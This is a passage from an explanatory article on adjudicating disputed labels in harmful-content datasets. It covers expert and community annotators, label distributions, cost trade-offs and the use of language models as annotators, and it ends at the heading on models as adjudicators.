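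Voting can also remove much of what the residents add. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) counted votes from students and residents together on the 1,851 tweets. At least one person saw aggression in 457 tweets, but only 185 of those kept the label after the vote. For loss, 308 of 397 kept it.

It may be better to separate the two kinds of expertise. For *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016), two young men from Chicago translated 800 tweets, describing their first reaction, the tone and the language, before the researchers assigned codes such as threat or grief. Adjudication could work the same way. The resident would note what a gesture means and how people there would take it, and the policy specialist would decide whether that amounts to a threat under the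 rules.

Policy experts are sometimes stricter than other raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports the judgements of 104 American raters of varied age and ethnicity, who all rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert found the conversation unsafe in 30% of the full set, and only the majority did in 4%.

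These experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so their answer is probably better than the majority's on whether a conversation breaks the company's policy. But the majority is a crude summary of 104 people, since a conversation that 45 of them found unsafe would count as safe. An expert who disagreed with the majority might have agreed with most of the raters in one ethnic group. Anyone can check this, because Aroyo and colleagues released every rating along with the raters' demographic details.

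### When the policy has no answer

A different objection applies to the compliment about women and politics. If the policy doesn't mention praise, an adjudicator who enters "violates" has added a rule rather than discovered what the policy requires.

When a definition of sexism does not settle whether a kind of compliment counts, an adjudicator who decides the question extends the definition. This is usually defended on the grounds that somebody must decide, and that one specialist will at least treat all such compliments alike. The defence is persuasive when the adjudicator works for the organisation that owns the policy, but less so for a research dataset whose gold labels are supposed to identify sexism in general. The adjudicator of such a dataset has no special right to extend the definition, and a classifier trained on her labels will apply her extension on platforms that never adopted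 it.

In both cases the adjudicator should say when she is making a rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators normally don't record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can later connect a label to the rule behind it. It proposes storing the guideline with each label. An adjudicator could do the same, and choose "no existing rule" when the codebook doesn't cover the case. Users could then tell where she made a new rule and where she applied an old one.

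Even an explicit rule may not settle where the boundary lies. The guidelines for the Arabic dataset in *What Majority Labels Hide* listed benevolent sexism as sexist and praise of women as not sexist, with paired examples. The annotators understood these guidelines well. They answered between 95% and 100% of the hidden test items correctly, and when a comment reappeared in a later batch, they gave the same answer 93% of the time. They still disagreed on a third of the comments. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of comments sexist and another 55%.

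The hidden items were all clear cases, so a good score on them showed only that the annotators knew the rule, not where each would set the threshold in borderline cases. An expert has her own threshold too. Deep knowledge of the policy makes her more reliable on cases it clearly covers, but adjudicators usually get cases it doesn't clearly cover.

An adjudicator's background may influence her decisions. One comment said that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice, and all three Egyptian annotators labelled it as not sexist. A secular adjudicator from another country could read the same definition of sexism and decide otherwise. Replacing her with someone from the annotators' community would remove that difference but give more weight to that community's norms, which some of the women affected may reject. Every adjudicator has a background, but a team can depend less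 on any one background by having several adjudicators decide a sample separately and reporting where they differ.

### Whether disagreement follows who the annotators are

Studies of sexism labels suggest that people's age, gender and ethnicity don't largely determine their labels, so recruiting a mix of people on those traits may not be enough to represent the main points of view.

In the first pilot for the Arabic dataset, the organisers accepted anyone living in the right country. Some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest, including those of a person of another nationality and one who had been born and lived outside the region. These differences suggest that background may affect labels, though they come from very few people. The organisers then required annotators to be nationals of the target country who were born and lived there, so the final dataset probably contains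 less disagreement than a broader group would have produced. Yet the annotators who met all three conditions, all aged between 20 and 31, still disagreed often. Each dialect had two men and one woman, so nobody can separate the effect of gender from one person's habits.

Annotators' attitudes may affect their labels more than their demographic categories do. Jiang and colleagues gave three surveys from social psychology to the 43 crowdworkers who relabelled the EDOS sexism data. Compared with middling scorers, people who scored high on social dominance, the view that some groups should rank above others, had about a fifth of the odds of calling a text sexist. The figure was similar for hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminism has disadvantaged men. High scorers on authoritarianism had about 14 times the odds. Men called more texts sexist than women did, but the difference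 was no longer significant after a correction for testing several factors at once.

These estimates are rough. The highest scorers on authoritarianism showed no clear effect, which is odd if the attitude itself makes people label more texts as sexist. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance, so some of them may not have read the texts carefully.

EXIST, an annual competition on detecting sexism in social media, provides a larger sample. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) analysed 348 annotators of the competition's English tweets from 2024. Individual annotators called between 10.5% and 93% of tweets sexist. Mohammadi and colleagues sorted the annotators into three groups by how they labelled, and these groups called an average of 22%, 44% and 64%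 of tweets sexist. Group membership was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country.

Each annotator saw only about 57 tweets, and different sets of six people saw different tweets, so part of the range reflects chance and differences between the tweets. More importantly, the groups mainly reflect how strict a person is overall. Men and women could call the same number of tweets sexist but choose different ones, and this analysis probably wouldn't show that difference.

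The Chicago study fits the view that demographic categories are a poor substitute for relevant knowledge. Both residents were African American, but so was one of the students, and both students found far less aggression than either resident. The residents had in common their years in or near the community that posted the tweets. A team looking for an adjudicator who understands a kind of abuse should therefore test whether candidates recognise it, rather than assume they will because of their ethnicity or gender.

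### What the prescriptive–descriptive distinction settles

Röttger and colleagues made the main attempt to say when a single gold label makes sense. They distinguish datasets meant to teach or test one policy, which suit a single label, from datasets meant to record what people believe, which do not.

The distinction also makes clear whose authority the labels rest on. Outsiders can read a written policy and object to it, which they can't do with rules an expert has never written down.

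Prescriptive annotation still involves personal judgement. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own views, and that biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit, so they recommend a diverse group of annotators for prescriptive projects too. This helps less when one expert settles every dispute, because the annotators' diversity then affects which posts she sees but not what she decides about them.

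The distinction also leaves open who should write the policy. Röttger and colleagues warn that the writing process may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. An adjudicator can't correct that omission later, because her job is to apply the policy. If the policy bans a reclaimed slur outright, for example, the correct label is "violates" even for an affectionate birthday message that contains the slur.

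Descriptive annotation has no correct answers, so it is hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless mistake. The person who marked the joke about the final as a threat may have had reason to take such messages seriously, or may have clicked the wrong box. The Chicago residents admitted sometimes choosing a label by accident, and Patton and colleagues think this may have been because they worked so fast.

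### Scoring and training on the spread of labels

A project can treat the spread of answers as the target instead of choosing one label. In the 2023 edition of the EXIST competition, six annotators, selected to vary in gender and age, labelled each tweet, and the organisers scored systems against both the majority label and the full distribution. According to *What Majority Labels Hide*, the best team under majority scoring came 14th to 16th when systems predicted the distribution. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a later edition with memes and TikTok videos. The 2026 edition adds measurements such as heart rate and eye movements from people who view the material, according to CLEF's *EXIST*.

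Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe another competition, which scores systems in two ways. In one task, the system predicts the distribution of labels. In the other, it predicts what each individual annotator said. For yes/no labels, the score for a predicted distribution is the Manhattan distance:

distance = 2 × |s − ŝ|

Here s is the share of annotators who said "yes" and ŝ is the share the system predicted. Suppose two of three annotators call the compliment sexist, so s is 0.67. A system that answers "sexist" with complete certainty is 0.67 away from them, while one that predicts a 60% share is only 0.13 away. Both systems count as correct when scored against the majority label.

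This method rewards a system for recognising that people disagree, but the target is imprecise. If half of all possible annotators would call a tweet sexist, the share in a sample of six will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution requires dozens or hundreds of annotators per item.

The question annotators answer also has to suit the purpose the labels will serve. ODESIA's *EXIST-2025*, which describes the tweet task, counts a tweet as sexist content if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. That definition may suit research on how sexism appears online, but a platform that used it to remove tweets would remove women's reports of harassment, however accurately its system predicted the annotators' answers.

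Training on distributions has so far brought modest gains. *What Majority Labels Hide* compares language models trained on majority labels, on the share of "sexist" votes, and on each annotator's labels separately. Averaged over two models and three dialects, F1 against the majority label was between 0.751 and 0.755 for every training method. The average Manhattan distance between the predictions and the annotators' votes fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with vote shares and 0.470 with individual labels. Training on vote shares mostly moved predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments and further from them on unanimous ones.

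None of these models could pick out the disputed comments reliably enough for a platform to depend on when choosing comments for human review. The best had an AUC of 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple model based on word frequencies.

Modelling separate points of view can also exaggerate them. Mohammadi and colleagues trained one model for each of their three groups of EXIST annotators. When they refined the models using only tweets on which the groups disagreed, the model for the least strict group labelled 1.5% of tweets sexist, while the group itself had labelled 21.5% sexist. The model for the strictest group labelled 95.3% sexist, compared with 63.5% for its annotators. Adding tweets on which the groups agreed corrected most of the exaggeration.

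Someone still has to decide how to act on a label distribution. If 40% of annotators think a joke is a threat, a platform must choose whether 40% is enough to remove it, and whether a resident's answer should count for more than a student's. Whoever sets that threshold and recruits the annotators holds much of the authority that the adjudicator had.

### Keeping the adjudicated label beside the originals

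A dataset that serves a policy is most useful when it is published with the adjudicator's label next to the original ones, as Vidgen and colleagues did with their dataset of tweets on East Asian prejudice. The original labels let others study the views that a vote would remove, as Pandya and colleagues' work on minority labels illustrates.

The record should include the adjudicator's reasons for her decision. For the compliment, it might contain the annotators' labels (one "allowed" and one "violates"), the adjudicator's label ("violates"), and a note that no existing rule covered praise. For the birthday message, it might include her assumption that the author was a friend. Users with a different policy on praise, or better information about the author, would then know which labels to change.

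Developers can report a classifier's results in the same way, with separate scores for posts the annotators agreed on, disputed posts that an existing rule settled, and disputed posts for which the adjudicator made a new rule. An error in the last group may mean only that the classifier's boundary between labels differs from the adjudicator's.

Publishing all the data and annotator details is not always safe. Blandfort and colleagues released only features extracted from the text and images of the Chicago tweets, because the police could use the tweets themselves against the young people who wrote them. Detailed information about annotators may also reveal who they are, especially when only three people labelled each part of a dataset.

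Publishing every annotator's labels also cannot recover opinions that nobody collected. If the two students had been the only people to label the Chicago tweets, their published labels would have shown that they rarely saw aggression and seldom disagreed, but nothing in the data would have pointed to the hand signs.

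## What adjudication costs and where to spend it

An adjudicated label costs two annotator judgements, plus an expert judgement if the item is disputed. Let d be the share of disputed items and c the price of one expert judgement, measured in annotator judgements. Then:

cost per item = 2 + d·c

If two annotators choose between two labels and are each wrong on 15% of items, independently, they disagree on 25.5% of items. Sending only those items to an expert is cheaper than collecting three votes on every item if an expert decision costs less than about 3.9 times as much as one annotator's label (1/0.255). It is cheaper than collecting five votes if an expert decision costs less than about 11.8 times as much (3/0.255).

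However, a team that votes can also save money by collecting a third vote only when the first two annotators disagree, because a third vote can't change the majority when they agree. This gives the same labels as three fixed votes but takes an average of 2 + d, or 2.26, judgements per item. Adjudication can match that cost only if an expert costs no more than an annotator. A team planning five votes can stop as soon as three agree, which takes 3.48 votes on average and lowers the break-even point from 11.8 to 5.8.

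| Scheme (independent errors) | Cost per item | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two votes, and a third if they differ | 2.26 | 6.1% |
| Three fixed votes | 3 | 6.1% |
| Up to five votes, stopping when three agree | 3.48 | 2.7% |
| Five fixed votes | 5 | 2.7% |
| Adjudicator, c = 4 | 3.02 | 3.5% |
| Adjudicator, c = 10 | 4.55 | 3.5% |

An adjudicator costs c − 1 annotator judgements more per disputed item than a third vote on demand, and is right more often. If a third annotator would be wrong on a share t of disputes and the adjudicator on a share a, each additional correct label costs (c − 1)/(t − a) judgements. With t at 15% and a at 5%, that is 30 judgements if c is 4 and 90 if c is 10. In the earlier example of misleading posts, a third annotator would be wrong on about 29% of disputes, and the cost at c = 10 falls to about 37 judgements. An expert is therefore better value on posts that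 mislead ordinary annotators than on posts where one of them was careless.

Dataset papers seldom report what their experts were paid or how long each dispute took, so c is usually a guess. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), a study of cheap and expensive training labels, prices them at $0.10 and $1, a ratio of 10, and calls the choice arbitrary. c can depend as much on time as on pay. If an expert earns three times an annotator's hourly rate and takes four times as long, because she opens the thread and writes down her reasons, c is 12. A team can time both jobs in a pilot to measure the difference.

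### How the policy changes the bill

A vague policy makes annotators disagree more often, which raises d. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, kappa was 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with a short definition. If the two labels were equally common, those values would mean disagreement on 11% and about 43% of posts. At c = 10, each post would take the equivalent of 3.1 annotator judgements with the detailed guidelines and 6.3 with the short definition. Over 20,000 posts, the difference is about 63,000 judgements, an effort that could instead go into a lot of work on the codebook. The true difference is probably larger, since an expert without a clear rule also needs longer for each dispute.

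A low cost doesn't mean that the labels are good, though. With the error correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the cost per item at c = 10 falls from 4.55 to 3.79, but the share of wrong labels doubles.

When violations are rare, expert adjudication is a small part of the total cost. In the invented queue of 10,000 posts with 100 violations, the annotators disagreed on 4.2%. At c = 10, the average cost per post is 2.42, and more than four-fifths of that pays for the first two labels, nearly all of them on harmless posts. Also sending the adjudicator the 68 posts that both annotators flagged would raise the average to only 2.49.

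### Scarce experts, queues and distressing posts

A project with enough money may still be unable to find a second expert. Two people settled all 4,478 disagreements over the tweets about East Asian prejudice, and few others knew that codebook as well. If one had left, the other would have had twice the work, and a replacement might have drawn the line between criticism and hostility differently. Written reasons for each decision make a replacement easier to train.

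A shortage of experts also causes delay. Suppose a team labels 10,000 posts a week and its annotators disagree on 25.5% of them. An adjudicator who takes three minutes per dispute and spends 30 hours a week on them can settle 600. The team needs more than four such people, and with only one, the backlog grows by 1,950 posts a week. Meanwhile, annotators keep making mistakes that the adjudicator's decisions would have corrected. An adjudicator who can't keep up should start with a random sample of each kind of dispute, to find gaps in the codebook early.

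Adjudicators of harmful content also read a more distressing selection of posts than annotators do. Experts on the East Asian prejudice dataset labelled 35% of the disputed tweets as hostile, while 19% of the whole dataset was hostile. If the work was split equally within each group, each of the 26 annotators read about 300 hostile tweets and each expert about 780. In the sexism dataset EDOS, about 40% of the disputes over whether a post was sexist ended with the label "sexist", compared with 24% of all posts. But four experts shared those disputes, so each probably read fewer sexist posts than an annotator did. Two of the four also worked as annotators.

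Counting posts understates the burden on an adjudicator, because she has to study each one closely and often read the conversation around it. Employers can limit her hours, rotate the work, let her refuse certain kinds of material and pay for counselling. Software can blur images or show them in greyscale, but this probably helps less in adjudication than in a first screening, because a dispute may depend on a small detail such as a hand sign. It is uncertain how well any of these measures prevents lasting psychological harm.

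Reducing the number of disputes that reach the adjudicator protects her more directly. A clearer codebook does this, and so does a narrower rule for which disagreements trigger adjudication. For example, if two annotators agree that a video breaks the policy and differ only on which category of violence it shows, a team that needs only a yes/no label doesn't need a third person to watch it.

Shorter sessions may also improve the labels. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, analysed the work records of a professional image-labelling platform and found that the main predictors of a worker disagreeing with the majority were long continuous activity, ambiguous images and differences in skill. These were ordinary labelling tasks, and distressing material may tire people sooner.

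### Cheaper repeated labels

Liao and colleagues used these predictors to save money. Before a worker starts a task, their method estimates how likely that person is to be in the minority, and cancels the assignment if the risk is too high. In tests on the platform's records, it removed 35% of the repeated labels while keeping more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

The method suits projects that take a majority vote, but it could do harm in dual annotation, where a dissenting answer sends the item to the expert. Cancelling the work of likely dissenters would make disputed items look agreed. Liao and colleagues also measured success by whether the majority label stayed the same, not by whether it was correct, so a community member who notices threats that others miss would look like a worker to avoid.

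Another way to save money is to collect many cheap labels and model each annotator's reliability, as Dawid and Skene did. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) applied a probabilistic model to crowdsourced word-sense labels and compared the results with conventional labelling by trained annotators. The crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much to collect, and the model gave a measure of certainty for each gold label.

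Dataset builders could use that certainty measure to send only doubtful items to an expert. But the saving depends on a crowd that understands the task, and the crowdworkers in the EDOS pilot did not.

### Test sets: more items or more labels

A team with money for 3,000 annotator judgements could label 3,000 test items once or 1,000 items three times. To find out which of two classifiers is more accurate, it should usually label 3,000 items once. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes/no labels and large budgets. For small budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer, and labelling each item once was the better choice in all of them.

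The reason is that tripling the number of items reduces random error more than two extra votes improve the labels. If each label is right with probability q, the expected gap between the two classifiers' scores is their true gap multiplied by 2q − 1. A majority of three makes that measured gap larger by a factor of:

1 + 2q(1 − q)

This factor is at most 1.5, and is 1.26 when q is 0.85. Tripling the number of items makes the measurement more precise by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

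The same reasoning gives a rough test for adjudication. Let e be an annotator's error rate and E the error rate of the finished labels. Adjudication helps to rank two classifiers only if:

(1 − 2E)² / (2 + d·c) > (1 − 2e)²

Suppose the adjudicator is wrong on 5% of disputes. If the annotators' error rate e is 15%, adjudication isn't worth buying even if the expert works for free, because the second annotator already costs too much. If e is 30%, annotators disagree on 42% of items (d = 0.42), and adjudication is worth buying while an expert decision costs less than about 4.2 times as much as an annotator's label (c < 4.2). When the goal is to rank two classifiers, expert time is therefore worth buying only if annotators are often wrong and the expert is cheap enough. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and don't favour either classifier.

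Dorner and Hardt list exceptions that often apply to harmful-content teams, such as when a team needs to know a classifier's actual accuracy, not just its rank. A classifier that is right on 90% of items would score only 78% against single labels that are wrong 15% of the time, if its errors were independent of the annotators'. A platform that must know how many threats it misses can't use that figure without correcting it.

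The rule also fails when label errors favour the worse classifier, which can happen if it was trained on labels from the same annotators. Labelling more items would then only make the wrong ranking more certain. Another exception is when unlabelled items take a lot of work to find, such as when a team has to search through thousands of posts to find one threat.

Dorner and Hardt still recommend several labels per item on a small sample at the start, to find ambiguities in the instructions. They note that buying a third label only when two annotators disagree could make repeated labels more competitive, but they don't analyse that scheme.

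Teams that want to compare classifiers with the whole spread of human opinion need far more people per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated ratings based on real datasets. One simulated model gave answers from the same distribution as people did, and a second model's answers were distorted. The table shows the smallest budget they tried that reliably told the two models apart at one level of distortion, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget:

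| Dataset | Majority label: total ratings | Per item | Spread of opinion: total ratings | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive posts, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

The simulations match Dorner and Hardt's conclusion that one or two ratings are enough for the majority label. The savings on the right of the table are less useful than they look, because 1,000 ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments. Eight comments can't represent all the content a policy forbids, such as threats, slurs and coded language, however precisely a team measures opinion about each comment.

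Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that one, three or five raters per item are often too few to measure the range of opinion, and that more than ten are often needed. They too recommend more items over more raters when the aim is to match the majority label.

The simulations may also underestimate how many raters a team needs, because they treat every rating as independent, while real raters are consistently strict or lenient across many items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for those habits, the best number of raters per toxic comment rose from 9 to 20.

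### Training sets: one label first, then a second look

For training data, whether to relabel items or label new ones depends on how noisy the labels are and how many unlabelled items are available. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) finds that when examples are cheap and annotations expensive, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, as long as worker quality is above a threshold. A model can average out scattered mistakes over many examples, but not mistakes that annotators share.

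Relabelling becomes more valuable as labels get noisier. *ActiveLab* (2023) tests a method that decides in each round whether to label a new example or get another opinion on an old one. In one experiment that began with 500 labelled and 1,500 unlabelled examples, models trained with relabelling were at least as accurate as those trained on single labels, and their advantage grew with noise. *ActiveLab* describes relabelling as vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. However, the small pool of new examples limited the possible gains from single labelling, so the threshold might be different for a platform with millions of posts.

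*Clean or Annotate* (2021) recommends saving part of the budget to recheck the training examples that the model gets wrong. This approach matched or beat the alternatives tested, including labelling everything several times. Like other methods that use a model's errors to choose what to recheck, it suits training sets but not test sets.

Expensive labels may be best for teams with large budgets. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, where a good label cost ten times as much as a weak one, it was best to buy only weak labels with $64 or less and only good labels with more than $1,024. A mixture was best for some budgets in between. These results are averages over five yes/no question-answering tasks, which a language model may need fewer examples to learn than a platform's own definition of harassment.

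For rare violations, the most economical plan may be to label every post once and have an expert check only the positives. In the invented queue of 10,000 posts, one annotator flags 80 of the 100 violations and 198 harmless posts. Suppose the expert checks all 278 and is wrong about 5% of each kind:

| Plan (c = 10) | Cost per post | Violations found | Harmless posts labelled "violates" |
|---|---|---|---|
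| One annotator, expert checks positives | 1.28 | 76 | 10 |
| Two annotators, expert settles disputes | 2.42 | 94 | 23 |

For the price of the second plan, the team could apply the first to about 19,000 posts and collect about 144 confirmed violations instead of 94. This makes the first plan better for training if more posts are free. It is unsuitable for a test set, because it would count 24 of every 100 violations as harmless, and these are likely to be the subtle ones.

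### Adjudicating a sample to estimate a trend

Researchers sometimes want an estimate for a whole dataset and don't need a gold label for each comment. For example, they may have a classifier's score for every Wikipedia comment and want to know whether logged-in editors make fewer personal attacks than anonymous ones. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show how to correct an estimate based on such scores with a random sample that annotators label and a smaller sample that an expert adjudicates.

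Their method replaces each item's unknown label with this quantity:

g + (R/π)(μ − g) + (RV/πρ)(A − μ)

Here g is a prediction of the expert's label from the classifier's score and the item's known characteristics, and μ is a prediction that also uses two annotators' labels. A is the expert's actual label. R is 1 if annotators labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if the expert labelled it and 0 otherwise. Each item has probability π of being in the annotators' sample (the audit), and each audited item has probability ρ of being adjudicated. If these are 10% and 25%, each adjudicated item represents 40 items, so the difference A − μ gets a weight of 40. On average, the weights cancel the errors in both predictions.

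Chew and Williams tested this on simulated sets of 50,000 items by estimating how strongly one characteristic of an item predicts its label, using a regression coefficient whose true value was 1. Estimates based on the classifier or on unadjudicated human labels were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Combining the two annotators' labels didn't help, because both were often wrong about the same hard items. With adjudication, the bias almost disappeared and the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Using the annotators' labels as well as the expert's reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest scenario, 10% in a realistic one and almost nothing in the hardest.

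Adjudication helped less with a simpler task, estimating the overall share of positive items. In the realistic scenario, the typical error was 1.7 percentage points with adjudication and 1.6 with the annotators' combined labels, presumably because missed positives and false alarms nearly cancelled out. But without adjudication, the 95% intervals contained the true share only 57% of the time, so a researcher relying on them would have been far too confident.

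To find out how much adjudication to do, Chew and Williams varied the audit rate (5%, 10% or 20% of all items) and the adjudication rate (10%, 25% or 50% of audited items). They also compared choosing items for the expert uniformly at random with favouring disputed items, which their default settings made 11 times as likely to be chosen as agreed ones. They recommend auditing 10–20% of items and adjudicating 10–25% of those, favouring disputed ones.

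The evidence for that preference is weak. In the simulations, using the annotators' labels improved on an estimate from the expert's labels alone, and this improvement was about 5 to 10 percentage points larger when disputes had priority, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Favouring disputes could also have enlarged the improvement by making the expert-only estimate worse. Chew and Williams don't directly compare the total error of the two ways of choosing items, so their results don't show that favouring disputes makes the final estimate more accurate.

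Items that annotators agree on must also have some chance of reaching the expert. If a team adjudicates only disputes, ρ is zero for agreed items, and weighting can't recover the errors that annotators agreed on. The team must also record each item's selection probability when it selects the item, because the method can't correct for unrecorded selection rules.

Auditing a sample can cost about a tenth as much as dual annotation of the full dataset. With 50,000 items, an audit rate of 10% and an adjudication rate of 25%, annotators make 10,000 judgements and the expert makes 1,250. At c = 10, the total cost is equivalent to 22,500 annotator judgements, or 0.45 per item. Full dual annotation with 25.5% of items in dispute would cost the equivalent of 4.55 per item.

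Adjudicator errors, however, directly affect the result. When Chew and Williams made about 5% of the expert's labels wrong, with more errors on items with a high value of the characteristic under study, the estimate was too low by about 0.13 and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. Some of the money saved could pay a second expert to recheck part of the adjudicated sample.

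## Language models as annotators and adjudicators

Language models can lower the cost of labelling by taking over one of four jobs. Each saves a different kind of human work and adds a different error:

| Job | What it saves | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two annotators | One human label per item | Mistakes that the model shares with the remaining annotator |
| Second opinion that triggers a review | Expert time on labels that are probably right | Wrong labels that the model repeats stay in the dataset |
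| Adjudicator | The expert's time | One model's threshold decides all the hard cases |
| Adviser to a human adjudicator | Time spent finding the relevant rule or passage | The expert may adopt wrong advice |

### One of the two annotators

In *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026), a human expert and the model OLMo2-32B labelled the same 1,615 claims from messages on a white-supremacist forum as worth fact-checking, too unimportant to check, or not factual. They disagreed on 754 claims (47%). A second expert settled these disagreements, seeing both labels in random order without knowing which was the model's. This expert chose the human's label in 78% of the cases, the model's in 18%, and a third answer in the rest.

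Ocampo and colleagues also had three experts label every claim, so the model's savings can be estimated. On average, two of those experts disagreed on about a third of the claims. Ordinary dual annotation would therefore have taken about 3,770 human judgements, compared with 2,369 with the model, a saving of 37%. But the model disagreed more often than a second expert would have, which meant 754 disputes for the more expensive adjudicator instead of about 540. Ignoring the cost of running the model, replacing an annotator with it saves money only if an adjudicator's decision costs less than about 7.5 times as much as an annotator's label.

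The final model-assisted labels agreed well with the all-human ones (kappa 0.80), partly because both sets used the first expert's labels. The model-assisted labels matched that expert's on about 90% of claims. Ocampo and colleagues had also chosen OLMo2-32B because it agreed with that expert more than 11 other models did, and this criterion may favour a model that shares the expert's mistakes.

A model's mistakes can also run mostly in one direction. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments without seeing the earlier labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 106 and with a Qwen model on 91. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with the model, the model had labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the expert had not, sometimes because the model treated an unclear comment as being about immigrants. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*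 (2026), GPT-5-mini changed 748 labels from "non-hate" to "hate" and 270 the other way, though some of the original labels may have been wrong.

Other models are too lenient. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* tested Nemotron-3-Super on 898 conversations between programmers. The model classified all 696 harmless ones correctly but missed half of the 202 toxic ones. If such a model were paired with a lenient annotator, both would miss many of the same violations and so agree on the wrong label. A team can run a pilot with blind expert labels to find out whether a model is too strict or too lenient before choosing an annotator to pair it with.

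*Peerify* (2026) used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its two annotators. The models labelled 800 claims from peer reviews of research papers, and a person resolved their disagreements without knowing which model had given which label. No person reviewed the labels on which the models agreed.

### Votes among several models

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared votes among models with votes among people. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta checked nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election for conspiracy, sensationalism, speculation, hate speech and satire. Three crowdworkers labelled each of 1,000 posts, and their majority label was the reference. Labelling those 1,000 posts cost between $0.05 and $9 per model, compared with an estimated $130 for a single crowdworker.

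The table gives each method's kappa with the crowd majority. It leaves out sensationalism and satire, whose published single-model figures are identical, probably because of a copying error.

| Category | Single models | Three-model votes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.31 |

A vote among models is therefore useful to a team that doesn't know which model is best, but on average it did no better than the best single model. Votes among five models agreed with the crowd slightly less than votes among three.

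The crowd majority is a weak reference because the workers agreed little on hate speech (average alpha 0.18). A panel of models could therefore agree less with the majority because it labelled more items correctly. Pairs of models agreed on hate speech much more than pairs of workers did (kappa 0.62 and 0.32). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models are reliable annotators, but the models may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

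Models from different companies are likely to make some of the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text. Their developers also tune them on similar examples of harmful content, some written by other models, and an annotation team then gives them all the same prompt. A code word that is rare in public text, like "the gardeners" in the earlier invented example, will probably mislead all of them. In the election study, five of the six models had knowledge cut-offs before the first post was written, so those five lacked the same news.

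Kohli measured an average error correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes and five to just under 2.0, so the last two models together add only about a quarter of a vote. If they are also less accurate than the first three, the panel of five can easily do worse than the panel of three.

### A second opinion that triggers a review

Models can cheaply recheck labels that people agreed on, as GPT-5 did for MDHJudgments. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tried this on four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. Models relabelled 160 items from each dataset. Two of the researchers, who saw neither the original label nor the models' label, then judged every item on which the two differed.

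The models contradicted between 17.5% and 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and the researchers found that between 28% and 62% of those labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong, so a team with little expert time should start with the confident disagreements. Nobody checked the labels that the models agreed with.

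*Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o in the same way on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers. When people relabelled the disputed comments without seeing the earlier labels, their labels matched GPT-4o's about 64% of the time. The share of comments labelled as hate speech rose from 20.7% to 25.2%. The corrected labels are probably better, but they also favour GPT-4o in any later test, because of the trigger bias described earlier.

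A second model is of little use for finding a first model's errors if it makes the same ones. In the GitHub study, a small model called Ministral labelled the 898 conversations, and the published rates imply that it got 78 wrong. A Qwen model gave a different label to 87 conversations, but only four of these were among the 78, and picking 87 at random would have found about eight. Because the label was yes or no, Qwen must have given the same wrong label as Ministral on Ministral's other 74 errors.

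A much simpler program was better than a second model at finding Ministral's errors. The researchers trained it on human-labelled conversations to recognise exchanges that Ministral tended to get wrong, such as those with rising tension but no open insults. The human labels showed where Ministral was weak, which a second model's opinion could not. The program flagged 80 conversations, including 54 of the 78 that Ministral got wrong.

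Disagreement between models is more useful for finding ambiguous posts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with people, and with each other, mainly on texts on which people also disagree. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts labelled passages on which models disagreed and explained their choices, and a model used the explanations to revise the codebook. The experts did not see the models' predictions, so the predictions could not influence their labels.

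### The model as adjudicator

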